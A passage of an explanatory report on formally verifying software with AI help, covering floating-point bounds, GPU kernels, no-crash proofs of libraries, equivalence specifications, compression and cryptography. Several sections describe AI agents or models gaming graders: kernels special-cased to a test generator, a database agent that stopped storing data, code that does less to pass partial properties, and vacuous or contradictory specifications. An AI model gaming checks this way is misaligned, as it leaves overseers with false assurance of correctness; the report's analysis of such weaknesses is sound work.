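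VCFloat2, by Andrew Appel and Ariel Kellison, automates a similar analysis inside Rocq, and its bounds can become part of a proof about a C program. In another approach, an unverified tool finds the bound and a small verified program checks it. FloVer is such a checker, and *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes its correctness proofs in both proof assistants.

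A loop over n numbers needs an invariant as well. For the sum, the invariant is that the error after i numbers is at most the bound for i numbers. FloatLib provides rounding theorems for use in such invariants, but it doesn't analyze whole programs automatically. It also runs slowly, taking about 139 nanoseconds for a 32-bit addition, compared with 23 for SoftFloat, an unverified software implementation.

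Dafny, Verus and Lean now all have some support for floating-point numbers. The *Types* chapter of Dafny's reference manual describes a double-precision type, `fp64`, and Dafny can prove that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 in this type. In specifications, `==` compares bits, so NaN equals itself and 0 differs from −0. A program can convert a finite `fp64` to Dafny's exact `real` type, so a specification can state the bound for a sum. Proving the bound may be difficult because, according to the manual, Z3 handles floating-point numbers poorly when they are combined with quantifiers such as `forall`. Verification can time out even when the program only converts an integer variable to `fp64`.

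Until recently, Lean programs could use floating-point numbers, but users could prove almost nothing about them in Lean. Lean 4.33.0, released in August 2026, added a logical model, and Lean can now prove the same fact about 0.1 + 0.2 by calculation. According to Lean's *Floating-Point Numbers*, the model covers arithmetic, square roots and comparisons, but not trigonometric functions or conversion between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The developers intend other libraries to provide the theory of floating-point numbers and connect it to this model.

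The standard library of Verus has a module for properties of floating-point values. VeriContest still excluded floating-point problems.

There is also little formalized numerical mathematics for a model to cite. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, searched the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and found 13 about finite precision, sensitivity to input errors, or the stability and convergence of numerical methods. Their Lean library, VSCL, adds selected results from standard textbooks, including some on how rounding errors accumulate.

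### How benchmarks avoid the problem

A specification can avoid rounding by constraining something other than the computed values. The vericoding benchmark has a task based on NumPy's convolution function, which slides one list along another and adds up products. Convolving 1, 2 with 3, 4 gives 3, 10, 8, but the specification constrains only the length of the output, so returning three zeros would also pass. Weak specifications also occur outside numerical tasks. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from all the benchmark's sources, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

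Other tasks replace floating-point numbers with integers, as in the Lean version of VeriContest, or with exact fractions, as in CLEVER's polynomial task. These are legitimate tasks, but a proof about exact numbers may not apply to the floating-point version of the same program. For example, a common way to find where a function crosses zero is to halve an interval repeatedly until it is shorter than some limit:

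```
while hi - lo > limit:
    mid := (lo + hi) / 2
    keep the half that contains the crossing
```

This bisection loop always finishes with exact fractions, but it can run forever with doubles near 1 and a limit of 10⁻¹⁷. Once `lo` and `hi` are neighbouring doubles, `mid` rounds to one of them and the interval stops shrinking.

### Programs with no agreed accuracy target

A simulation can be wrong because its equations describe the physical world badly, because its method replaces continuous time and space with small steps, or because the computer rounds each result. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) describes a proof about a C program that simulates waves. The proof treats the method's error and the rounding error separately, using Rocq for both and Gappa to help with the rounding. This worked because the equation has an exact solution to compare with. The proof can't establish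 whether the equation describes a particular wave well enough, or how much error an engineer should accept.

For some simulations, no useful bound exists on the error in the final answer. Repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x) roughly doubles any small error at each step. After about 60 steps in double precision, a program that uses this formula and one that uses the equivalent 4x − 4x² usually give unrelated results. A specification could still bound the error of each step or require x to stay between 0 and 1, but someone would have to decide whether that is enough. Weather models have the same problem on a much larger scale.

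Machine learning adds to the problem by using very low precision to save time and memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a model's weight is 1 and training adds 0.001 to it, the result rounds back to 1. After a thousand such updates, the weight should be 2 but is still 1, even though every addition was correctly rounded. George and colleagues note that developers avoid such losses by keeping some values in higher precision, so the specification has to include the precision of each step. *FLoPS* (2026) provides a Lean model of P3109, a planned family of low-precision formats for machine learning, but a precisely defined format doesn't determine how much error a network can tolerate. Developers usually judge that by how well the whole network performs.

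### GPU kernels written by models

GPU kernels, which are unrelated to operating system kernels, are small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Language models now write many of them, usually as faster versions of code in PyTorch, a Python library. Verifying a kernel mostly means checking that it is equivalent to the original code, and the result depends on how equivalence is defined.

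Several systems that verify kernels ignore rounding. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which can verify matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention, a central operation in language models. *ProofWright* (2025) proved memory safety and the absence of data races for 74% of the model-written kernels on one set of tasks, but showed equivalence only for some kernels that process each element separately. *LARK* (Constantinides and Cheng, 2026) used agents and Lean to verify 9 of 10 kernels sampled from popular software for running language models, and found a new data race in the tenth.

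LARK compares programs under exact arithmetic, which allows kernels to add numbers in any order but can hide serious numerical faults. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Numerically stable code first subtracts the largest score from every score. Without this step, a score of 100 makes the exponential overflow in 32-bit precision, and the kernel returns NaN. A comparison under exact arithmetic can't detect the missing step, because the subtraction doesn't change the exact result.

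Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead required the same 32-bit result for every input. They gave two models 30 PyTorch programs and up to five valid attempts at each:

| Model | Same results proved in Lean | Memory and thread safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The proofs caught mistakes that tests would probably miss. In one kernel, Opus 5's function for replacing negative numbers with 0 returned −0 when given −0, while the original returned 0. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax used a built-in maximum that ignores NaN, while the original passes it on. The −0 mistake hardly matters to most users, but ignoring NaN could hide an earlier failure.

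Browne and colleagues treat exponentials as unknown functions, so their result assumes that the original and the kernel use the same exponential function. They prove equivalence for a sequential translation of each kernel and assume the translator is correct. The order of addition is part of the specification, which rules out many of the usual ways to speed up a sum by splitting it among threads. They aimed for correctness rather than speed, but people generally want new kernels for their speed.

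An error bound would allow such changes while still excluding bad arithmetic. For some operations, people already agree on one. A QR factorization writes a matrix A as a product QR, where Q is orthogonal (its columns have length 1 and are at right angles) and R has only zeros below its diagonal. In a 2026 competition for fast GPU kernels, the accuracy requirements for an n × n matrix were:

```
‖R − QᵀA‖₁  ≤  20 n ε ‖A‖₁
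‖QᵀQ − I‖₁  ≤  100 n ε          with ε = 2⁻²³
```

The double bars denote the size of a matrix. The top line limits how far the product of the factors can be from A, and the other limits how far Q can be from orthogonal. All returned values also had to be finite.

The competition checked these requirements only by testing. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the five highest-ranked kernels, all of which had passed, on 1,050 further cases from the competition's own generator. Every kernel failed at least three cases, and the winner, which was 107 times faster than the baseline, failed 155, while the baseline passed them all. At least some competitors used AI coding agents, and four of the five kernels contained special code for the kinds of matrix the generator produced. One checked four matrices in each batch and, if they matched a known pattern, factored only 768 of the 1,024 columns. To pass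 a verifier, that shortcut would have to meet both tolerances for every batch that triggers it.

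## Memory safety, absence of crashes and termination as partial grades

A grader without a full specification can still require that a program never fails in certain ways. Such a requirement is a partial property, because it rules out some failures without fixing what the program should compute. The most common ones are:

- Memory safety: every read or write through a pointer stays inside a piece of memory that the program has allocated and not yet freed, and the program frees each piece at most once.
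- Panic-freedom: the program never stops itself because of an error. Rust's name for such a stop is a panic, and typical causes are division by zero, an array position out of range and a failed assertion.
- Absence of overflow: the result of every integer calculation fits in its type.
- Termination: every run finishes after a finite number of steps.

A memory-safe program can still panic. If a Rust program tries to read past the end of an array, it panics, which prevents the invalid read but stops the program. A C program may instead read the memory after the array and keep running, perhaps leaking part of a password.

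In terms of states and steps, the properties take two forms:

```
memory safety, panic-freedom,       no reachable state is in Bad
absence of overflow:

termination:                        no run  s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → …  is infinite
```

Every property here except termination is a safety property, where `Bad` is the set of states in which the program has just broken the rule. Termination is a liveness property, which verifiers usually prove with a shrinking quantity, as in `Max`. A program that terminates can still run for any length of time. For example, a loop that counts to 2⁶⁴ terminates, but it would take about 585 years at a billion passes per second.

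### One statement for every program

None of these definitions mentions what the program is for. SV-COMP, a yearly competition for automatic verifiers, relies on this. It has tens of thousands of C programs, and three of the statements it uses for them are:

```
CHECK( init(main()), LTL(G valid-deref) )
CHECK( init(main()), LTL(G ! overflow) )
CHECK( init(main()), LTL(F end) )
```

`G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually". The lines require that the program follows only valid pointers, that it never overflows, and that it eventually ends. SV-COMP has separate categories for memory safety, overflow and termination. Other categories cover concurrent programs, larger software such as Linux drivers, and whether a program can reach a marked error.

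Proving that a single function never panics often requires a precondition. For example, a function that returns element i of an array panics if i is too large, so its specification must require i to be smaller than the array's length. The grader should write the precondition, because a model could make the specification vacuous by choosing one that no input satisfies. Complete programs mostly don't need preconditions, because they have to handle any input.

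### A program that always returns zero

The following program meets all four properties for every array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The incorrect `Max` never accesses the array, does no arithmetic and has no loop. Without its precondition, the correct `Max` scores lower on the same grade because it fails on the empty array.

Real software can also go wrong without crashing. *sshole, or when are we finally going to get rid of C?* (sunshowers, November 2026) describes a flaw that let strangers log in to some Linux machines. Unix systems store `*` in place of a password hash to mark a locked account. The C library musl also returned `*` when a password was too long to hash. A very long password therefore matched the entry for a locked account and let the attacker in, possibly with full control of the machine.

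That sequence can happen without an invalid pointer, a panic or an endless loop. The POSIX standard requires the hashing function to return a null pointer on failure, but musl's developers chose to return `*` because some programs didn't check for null. Such programs usually crash when they use the null pointer, so the change probably prevented crashes, and a no-crash grade would have favoured it. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), bugs of this type, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect.

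### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest verification project so far nevertheless used partial properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced in collaboration with Theorem, a verification start-up.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of bytes to a library. A fuzzer then runs it on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. For a library that reads XML documents, a fuzz test might be:

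```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  Document *doc = parse_xml(data, size);
  free_document(doc);
  return 0;
}
```

Whoever wrote this had already decided which function to examine and that it must survive any bytes at all. To get a theorem, one only has to replace the inputs the fuzzer happens to try with every input up to a limit. In outline:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB,
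    the compiled test program, run on that input, exits normally
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. A theorem that the program exits normally also establishes termination, because a program that runs forever never exits. The number of inputs the theorem covers has more than 150 million digits.

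The theorems are about compiled RISC-V machine code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. Each program is single-threaded and contains all the library code it needs. The formal model describes Linux and gives the program a fixed amount of memory. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, about two per library.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 900 times the length of seL4's proof. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Someone has to check the model of the processor and Linux that all 239 theorems share, but nobody has to read the proofs themselves.

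Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. Fuzzing can miss a bug for years if only an unlikely combination of bytes triggers it, but a proof attempt fails at any instruction that can go wrong.

For a typical library, the results answer some questions and leave others open:

| Question | What the theorem establishes |
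|---|---|
| Can the code that the fuzz test runs crash on an input under 64 MB? | No, within the model |
| Can it crash on a larger input? | Nothing |
| Can a function that the fuzz test never calls crash? | Nothing |
| Does the library return the right answer? | Only what the fuzz test asserts |
| Is the library safe in a program with several threads? | Nothing |
| Is the version for ordinary PCs safe? | Nothing directly, since its machine code is different |
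| Was the library safe before Claude patched it? | Nothing, and often it was not |

The project also proved some functional results, including that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published standard. For most of the libraries, though, "formally verified" means only what the table lists. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the field, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the phrase for very different things. The count of 239 excludes further targets that Anthropic could not prove, whose specifications it is publishing, so the count is not a success rate.

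The gap between the model and ordinary computers may close fairly soon. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to the C library glibc. The proofs used a different C library, musl. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team released a Lean proof about a complete x86 program that includes glibc.

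That was harder than the RISC-V equivalent. On the processor the team modelled, glibc's function for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The x86 theorem is also weaker in one respect, because it doesn't rule out a crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs. It assumes one specific processor, a kernel in which memory requests always succeed, and no outside interference.

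### What a bound does to the guarantee

Automatic tools have checked partial properties for much longer, usually by bounded model checking. CBMC does this for C. Amazon developed Kani, which uses CBMC to do the same for Rust. The first Rust function below copies a list into a 16-byte array and panics if the list has more than 16 elements. The second is a harness, which tells Kani what to check.

```
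fn copy(data: &[u8]) -> [u8; 16] {
    let mut out = [0; 16];
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < data.len() {
        out[i] = data[i];
        i += 1;
    }
    out
}

#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(9)]
fn check_copy() {
    let data: [u8; 8] = kani::any();
    let n: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n <= 8);
    copy(&data[..n]);
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for every possible value, so the harness covers every list of up to eight bytes. Kani unrolls the loop into a fixed number of copies of its body, turns the result into a logical formula, and has a solver search for values that cause a panic. It needs no loop invariant, because no loop remains. The solver finds no such values, so the check succeeds for more than 18 quintillion inputs, although the function is still wrong for a list of 17 bytes.

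The harness contains two limits, which affect the guarantee differently. The eight-byte limit is part of the theorem, which is true but doesn't cover longer lists. The number in `unwind` limits how far Kani unrolls the loop. If it were 5, the unrolled loop would stop before the end of some lists within the eight-byte limit. Kani therefore adds a check, called the unwinding assertion, which reports a failure if the loop may not have finished by then. With that check switched off, Kani would ignore the longer runs and report success, even though the proof would no longer cover every list of up to eight bytes.

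SV-COMP's scoring discourages treating a bounded search as a full proof. A verifier earns two points for a correct proof and one for finding a real bug, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for declaring a faulty program correct.

The 64 MB limit in the Anthropic proofs is similar to the eight-byte limit but matters much less in practice. A program that uses one of those libraries can reject larger files with a single line of code, and few users would notice, whereas an eight-byte limit would make most libraries useless. Small bounds are also especially risky in training, because a model could learn to write code that works up to the bound and takes shortcuts beyond it.

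Removing the bound requires some form of induction. *Kani* (2026) describes loop contracts, which let the tool reason from an invariant instead of unrolling the loop, and function contracts, which state preconditions and postconditions. In case studies on industrial Rust projects, contracts extended the checks from panic-freedom to functional correctness and exposed six previously unknown bugs. ESBMC, which began as a fork of CBMC, can also attempt proofs by induction, according to the Rust Foundation's *Expanding the Rust Formal Verification Ecosystem*. But contracts are specifications, so someone has to write them for each function.

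### Rust's standard library

The largest use of Kani so far is on Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program depends on. Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety for ordinary code, but the library also contains code marked `unsafe`. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains that such code may do five things the compiler doesn't check, such as following raw pointers. An error in that code can break memory safety in any program that calls it.

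The organisers of the effort to verify the Rust standard library chose to focus on memory safety and some related errors. The project's handbook, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, lists the lack of a specification as the first difficulty. Rust's documentation does list the behaviour the language forbids, but for functional correctness there is no real consensus even on what to cover, according to *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)* (2025).

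The Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services opened the work to outside contributors as a contest in November 2024. A talk at RustConf (2026) reported that by September 2026, more than 11,000 functions had machine-checked proofs that they are free of key memory-safety violations. Most of the growth came from automation, as one new tool generated more harnesses in weeks than people had written in over a year. The tool could do this because the property is the same for every function. Kani now checks over 16,000 harnesses each time the code changes.

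Tautschnig (2026) acknowledges in *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* that a fully verified library is still some way off. Generic functions are one obstacle, because a function that sorts a list of any type has infinitely many versions and a harness normally checks one type at a time. Concurrency is another. Intrinsics are also difficult because the compiler supplies these operations itself, so a verifier has to model them separately.

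### Partial properties as grades and rewards

Partial properties take little effort to use as grades and are hard to get wrong, because experts can review one statement carefully and then apply it to any number of programs. Each reference specification in CLEVER, by contrast, needed its own review. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Partial properties avoid much of that bottleneck.

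However, a model can earn the grade by writing code that does less. A parser that rejects every document as malformed never crashes. In Rust, replacing `x + y` with `x.wrapping_add(y)` removes a possible panic, but a sum that is too large wraps round to a wrong number. Replacing `a[i]` with `a.get(i).copied().unwrap_or(0)` returns 0 whenever the position is out of range. Such edits can be right for a particular program, but made routinely they turn visible failures into wrong answers that nobody notices. A model trained only on panic-freedom would have a strong incentive to make them. Patches carry the same risk, since a version of libexpat that refused all XML would be much easier to prove safe.

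The obvious remedy is to require ordinary tests as well. The table applies both grades to several programs for finding the largest element of a non-empty array:

| Program | Partial properties | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The correct `Max` | Pass | Pass |
| Always returns 0 | Pass | Fail |
| Reads one position past the end, in C | Fail | May pass |
| Starts from 0 instead of the first element | Pass | Pass, unless some array is all negative |
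| Returns stored answers for the test arrays and 0 for others | Pass | Pass, if the model has seen the tests |

The combination works well against programs that do nothing and against memory errors that appear only on rare inputs. It adds nothing to the tests when a program returns a wrong answer without failing, as in the last two rows, so the tests must still be secret and thorough. It is a large improvement on tests alone for a parser that reads untrusted files, where a memory error could let an attacker take over the machine. The improvement is much smaller for a payroll program in Python, where the language already prevents most memory errors and the main danger is a wrong sum.

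The no-crash theorem also rules out failed assertions, so adding assertions lets it prove more about the program. A fuzz test for a compression library can compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original. A proof that the test never fails then covers every input up to the limit. Models can help find such properties. In an earlier Anthropic project, an agent read functions' documentation and existing tests, inferred properties that should hold, and tested them on more than 100 popular Python packages. A numerically unstable calculation caused one of the bugs it found, in a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution.

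For the array maximum, the assertions would be:

```
m = max(a, n);
found = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
  assert(a[i] <= m);
  if (a[i] == m) found = 1;
}
assert(found);
```

A program that returns 0 for the inputs −3 and −5 now fails. But these lines are the two postconditions of `Max` written in C, so someone still had to write the full specification.

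## Using a trusted implementation or an existing standard as the specification

Somebody had to write out the postconditions of `Max` because nothing else defined its result. For some software, people can skip most of that work. A company moving a program from Python to Rust can require the new version to do whatever the old one did, and a programmer writing a compression library can follow a published standard.

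### Matching an older program

A reference implementation is a trusted program whose behaviour a new program must match. In the simplest case, the whole specification is:

```
for every valid input x:   new(x) = old(x)
```

If the old program always gives the same output for the same input, it makes a strong specification, and the person writing the specification doesn't need to know what the program is for. This approach suits any task that should change how a program works without changing its results, such as translation into another programming language, optimisation (making a program faster) or refactoring (reorganising its code).

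For many programs, someone must first decide which results to compare. Two versions of a web server may arrange their data differently in memory, which no user can see, so a sensible specification compares only observable behaviour, such as replies and saved files. If it leaves out a behaviour that matters, a faulty program can pass. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The faster version passed its tests, and it could also pass a specification that compared only the replies to queries and didn't check whether data survived a restart.

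If the reference allows more than one result, the right relation is refinement, which lets the new program give any of them. For example, a route planner may return either of two equally short routes. But an ordinary program used as the reference returns only one of them, so someone has to specify which other answers are acceptable.

### The midpoint of two array indices

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the element halfway between two positions, `lo` and `hi`. Here are two ways to compute the midpoint:

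```
old:   (lo + hi) / 2
new:   lo + (hi - lo) / 2
```

For mathematical integers, they always agree. A 32-bit integer in Java, however, can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and larger results wrap round to negative numbers. If `lo` is 1,500,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, the two versions give:

| | Intermediate result | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3,500,000,000, which wraps to −794,967,296 | −397,483,648 |
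| New | 500,000,000 | 1,750,000,000 |

The old version then tries to read a negative position and fails. Java's standard library had this bug for about nine years.

If a grader uses the old version as the reference, the correct rewrite fails and a program that reproduces the negative number passes. Adding a precondition that `lo + hi` must fit in 32 bits lets the correct rewrite pass, but a rewrite that still has the bug passes too. The grader could instead require the exact midpoint in mathematical integers, but someone would have to write that as an ordinary postcondition.

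The result would differ again in C, because the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined and a program may do anything when it happens. Under refinement, the correct rewrite would therefore pass, but a rewrite that erases the disk whenever the sum is too large would also pass.

Requiring equivalence also preserves behaviour that nobody chose, which users sometimes need. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the Python service that connects customers and the company's own apps to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers, and a complete definition of correct behaviour is hard to write. Anthropic therefore used the existing service as the reference, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. Comparing two running services can miss differences that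 no request triggers, so it does not prove equivalence.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have a simpler check. They write C code, compile it with the compiler that the original developers used, and compare the result with the published game byte by byte. An exact match makes a proof of equivalence unnecessary, because the two programs are identical. The check doesn't work for versions built for another processor, because their machine code has to be different. People mostly test those versions by playing them.

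### From C to Rust

Equivalence proofs would be especially useful for moving old C code to Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors. The theorem would be that the Rust program refines the C program, meaning it gives the same result for every input on which the C program's behaviour is defined. To prove this, someone must relate C's raw memory to Rust's owned values, much as the page-table proof relates a map to numbers in memory.

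Two projects that replace C code instead specify what the new code should do, without proving anything about the old code. One is Microsoft's SymCrypt, which engineers are rewriting in Rust. According to the Lean developers' talk, the proofs adapt as engineers add optimisations for particular processors. Lorica notes that AI helps construct the proofs, but experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions. The other project, described below, is lean-zip, a version of the C compression library zlib.

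### One specification generator for 1,276 translations

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, describes a way to define equivalence once for a whole class of tasks. The team built a specification generator, a program that reads any Rocq source and produces the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. People review the generator, but don't have to review each theorem it produces.

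A translation goes through five steps:

1. The generator writes the theorem.
2. A model translates the Rocq source into Lean.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both sides of the comparison are in one language.
4. The model proves in Rocq that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks the proof, the theorem and any extra assumptions.

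Equivalence can't mean strict equality, because Rocq treats two identical definitions of a data type in different files as different types. The theorem instead requires functions that convert between the types without losing anything:

```
from(to(a)) = a        to(from(b)) = b

a value a matches a value b if   to(a) = b
```

This definition is too weak for theorems. Lean treats all proofs of the same theorem as equal, so one can convert a proof of any true statement into a proof of any other and back. If a compiler is correct, "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore also requires the two statements to match part by part.

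The grader also has to stop a model from making the source's assumptions contradictory. For example, if the Rocq source assumes that the real numbers exist and lists their properties without defining them, a model could define them in Lean as an empty type, derive a contradiction from the listed properties, and use it to prove that every translation is correct.

The team applied the method to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and formal reasoning about programs. For theorems, the models translated only the statements, not the proofs. They handled 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97%) without help. Six very hard statements blocked the remaining 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The final translation turns about 6,000 lines of Rocq into 25,000 lines of Lean, with 215,000 lines of proof.

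Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones. The models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine dependencies at once, so the team gave them the earlier translations that had passed.

Theorem Labs claims a 350-fold speed-up, from an estimated 2.75 person-years to 15 hours. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and exclude the work of building the generator and the agents. Nobody did the whole translation by hand for comparison. The estimate comes mainly from earlier verification projects, whose median output was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. Theorem Labs says it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. Its figure of 2.5 years for verification roughly fits the 6,000 lines of Rocq instead. The models clearly saved a great deal of work, but the 350-fold figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

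The approach would be harder to apply to C or Python than to Rocq and Lean, which are exactly defined and have similar logics. Theorem Labs argues that much feature work also preserves existing behaviour, so the old specification would cover most of a new version. Someone would still have to specify what the feature adds.

### Compression

In early 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip and proved its main theorem, which in slightly simplified form is:

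```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1073741824) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data under one gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. A later version lets the caller choose the size limit.

The theorem is short because it doesn't mention the zlib format. Like the MQTT proofs, it therefore can't show that the code follows the standard. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The project also has proofs about parts of the format, and lean-zip passes zlib's test suite.

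Proofs can cover the format if someone formalises the standard. Deflate, the compression method that zlib uses, allows many compressed forms of the same data but gives each valid form only one meaning. A fuller specification is therefore:

```
decompress(z) = meaning(z)         for every valid compressed form z
meaning(compress(data)) = data     for every data
```

The specification of `decompress` is strong, but the one for `compress` is deliberately weak so that programmers can look for better ways to compress. It even allows a compressor that saves no space, because Deflate lets a program store data uncompressed.

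The definition of `meaning` has to come from the Deflate standard, RFC 1951, which is one of the numbered documents that define many internet formats and protocols. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, found parts of the standard unclear and wrote a rigorous mathematical version. They also produced a verified implementation that was reasonably fast on files of several megabytes. Senjak (2018) describes the formal standard as well tested. Testing matters here because no proof can show that the formal standard matches the English text.

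Even a complete standard can be hard to formalise. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes writing a Lean decompressor for the Zstandard compression format. The format's standard, RFC 8878, contains everything an implementer needs, but Langley had to read one section half a dozen times to understand it.

A formalisation can include checks on itself. Part of Zstandard's decoder moves between numbered states. Each state stands for one symbol and leads to a range of possible next states. For each symbol, these ranges must together cover every state exactly once. In Langley's example with 16 states, the five states for the symbol B lead to states 4–7, 8–11, 12–15, 0–1 and 2–3. If someone miscopied the algorithm that builds the table of states, a proof of this rule would probably fail.

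In 2012, Cuoq, in *Formally verifying zlib*, quoted a fellow researcher's wish for a proved-correct gzip that was "respectably fast". The 2026 project that produced the no-crash proofs came close. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel meets RFC 1950, which defines the header and checksum that zlib puts around Deflate data. Some of that standard translates directly into logic. For example, the first two bytes must satisfy:

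```
(256 × first byte + second byte) mod 31 = 0
```

Many zlib files start with the bytes 120 and 156, which give 30,876, or 996 × 31.

Proofs about compression also make optimisation safer. AI agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In a benchmark that Lorica cites, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Some other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

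*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory errors in the application's code. But a 156-byte ZIP archive with a declared content size of several exabytes crashed the unverified archive reader. A similar archive caused a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs and that is part of the trusted base.

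### Cryptography

Cryptographic standards are often close to code already. The cipher ChaCha20, which protects much web traffic, repeatedly applies these steps to four 32-bit numbers:

```
a += b;  d ^= a;  d <<<= 16
c += d;  b ^= c;  b <<<= 12
a += b;  d ^= a;  d <<<= 8
c += d;  b ^= c;  b <<<= 7
```

Addition wraps round at 2³², `^` is bitwise exclusive-or, and `<<<` rotates the bits to the left. The standard, RFC 8439, gives these steps with sample inputs and outputs. The researchers who built HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, wrote a formal version of the cipher in under 100 lines of the verification language F*. They then proved that a faster version, which compiles to C, computes the same function. Running the standard's samples on the formal version helps catch mistakes made in copying the steps from the standard.

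A cryptographic function can have a short specification and still be very hard to verify. The library curve25519-dalek calculates with whole numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These are too large for one machine integer, so on 64-bit processors the library usually stores each number in five parts of about 51 bits. Multiplication has to satisfy:

```
value(a) = a₀ + 2⁵¹·a₁ + 2¹⁰²·a₂ + 2¹⁵³·a₃ + 2²⁰⁴·a₄

value(result) ≡ value(a) × value(b)   (mod 2²⁵⁵ − 19)
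```

The proof must show that no intermediate sum overflows and that every carry goes to the right place. Tan's Dalek-Bench is a set of Lean tasks from this library that require proofs like this, and many of them need several smaller results to be proved first. Tan concluded from the weak early scores that systems need better ways to measure progress on an unfinished proof and to choose their tools. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean developers have since started Signal Shot, which aims to verify the whole Signal protocol and its Rust code.

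Experts can make mistakes when they formalise a standard. Symbolic Software (2026) reports two bugs in the formal specification that the cryptographic library libcrux uses for ML-KEM, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with libcrux's developers, who had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Comparing a formal specification with an independent implementation might reveal such mistakes in the specification.

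Sometimes the specification comes from mathematics. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Tests can hardly show that the noise follows exactly the right distribution, but SampCert, which Amazon Web Services uses, has a Lean proof that its noise does. The proof is over 12,000 lines long and uses existing theorems from Mathlib.

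### Languages, processors and smart contracts

Each program a compiler translates serves as the specification for the compiler's output, because the machine code must behave as the source program allows. CompCert's theorem therefore covers all the C programs that CompCert compiles, much as the specification generator covers all Rocq sources. The theorem still needs formal definitions of C and of each processor's instructions. Some languages already have a formal definition. The WebAssembly standard, for instance, defines a portable machine language in both formal rules and prose.

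Instruction sets are also fairly small. FICTION-ZJU's *Paper Accepted by OOPSLA 2026* announces a Rocq definition of all 160 sequential instructions of eBPF, a machine language for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Yuan, Tang and their colleagues wrote a definition that can run programs, so people can test it. They used it to prove that part of the kernel's eBPF safety checker is sound, and found new kernel bugs.

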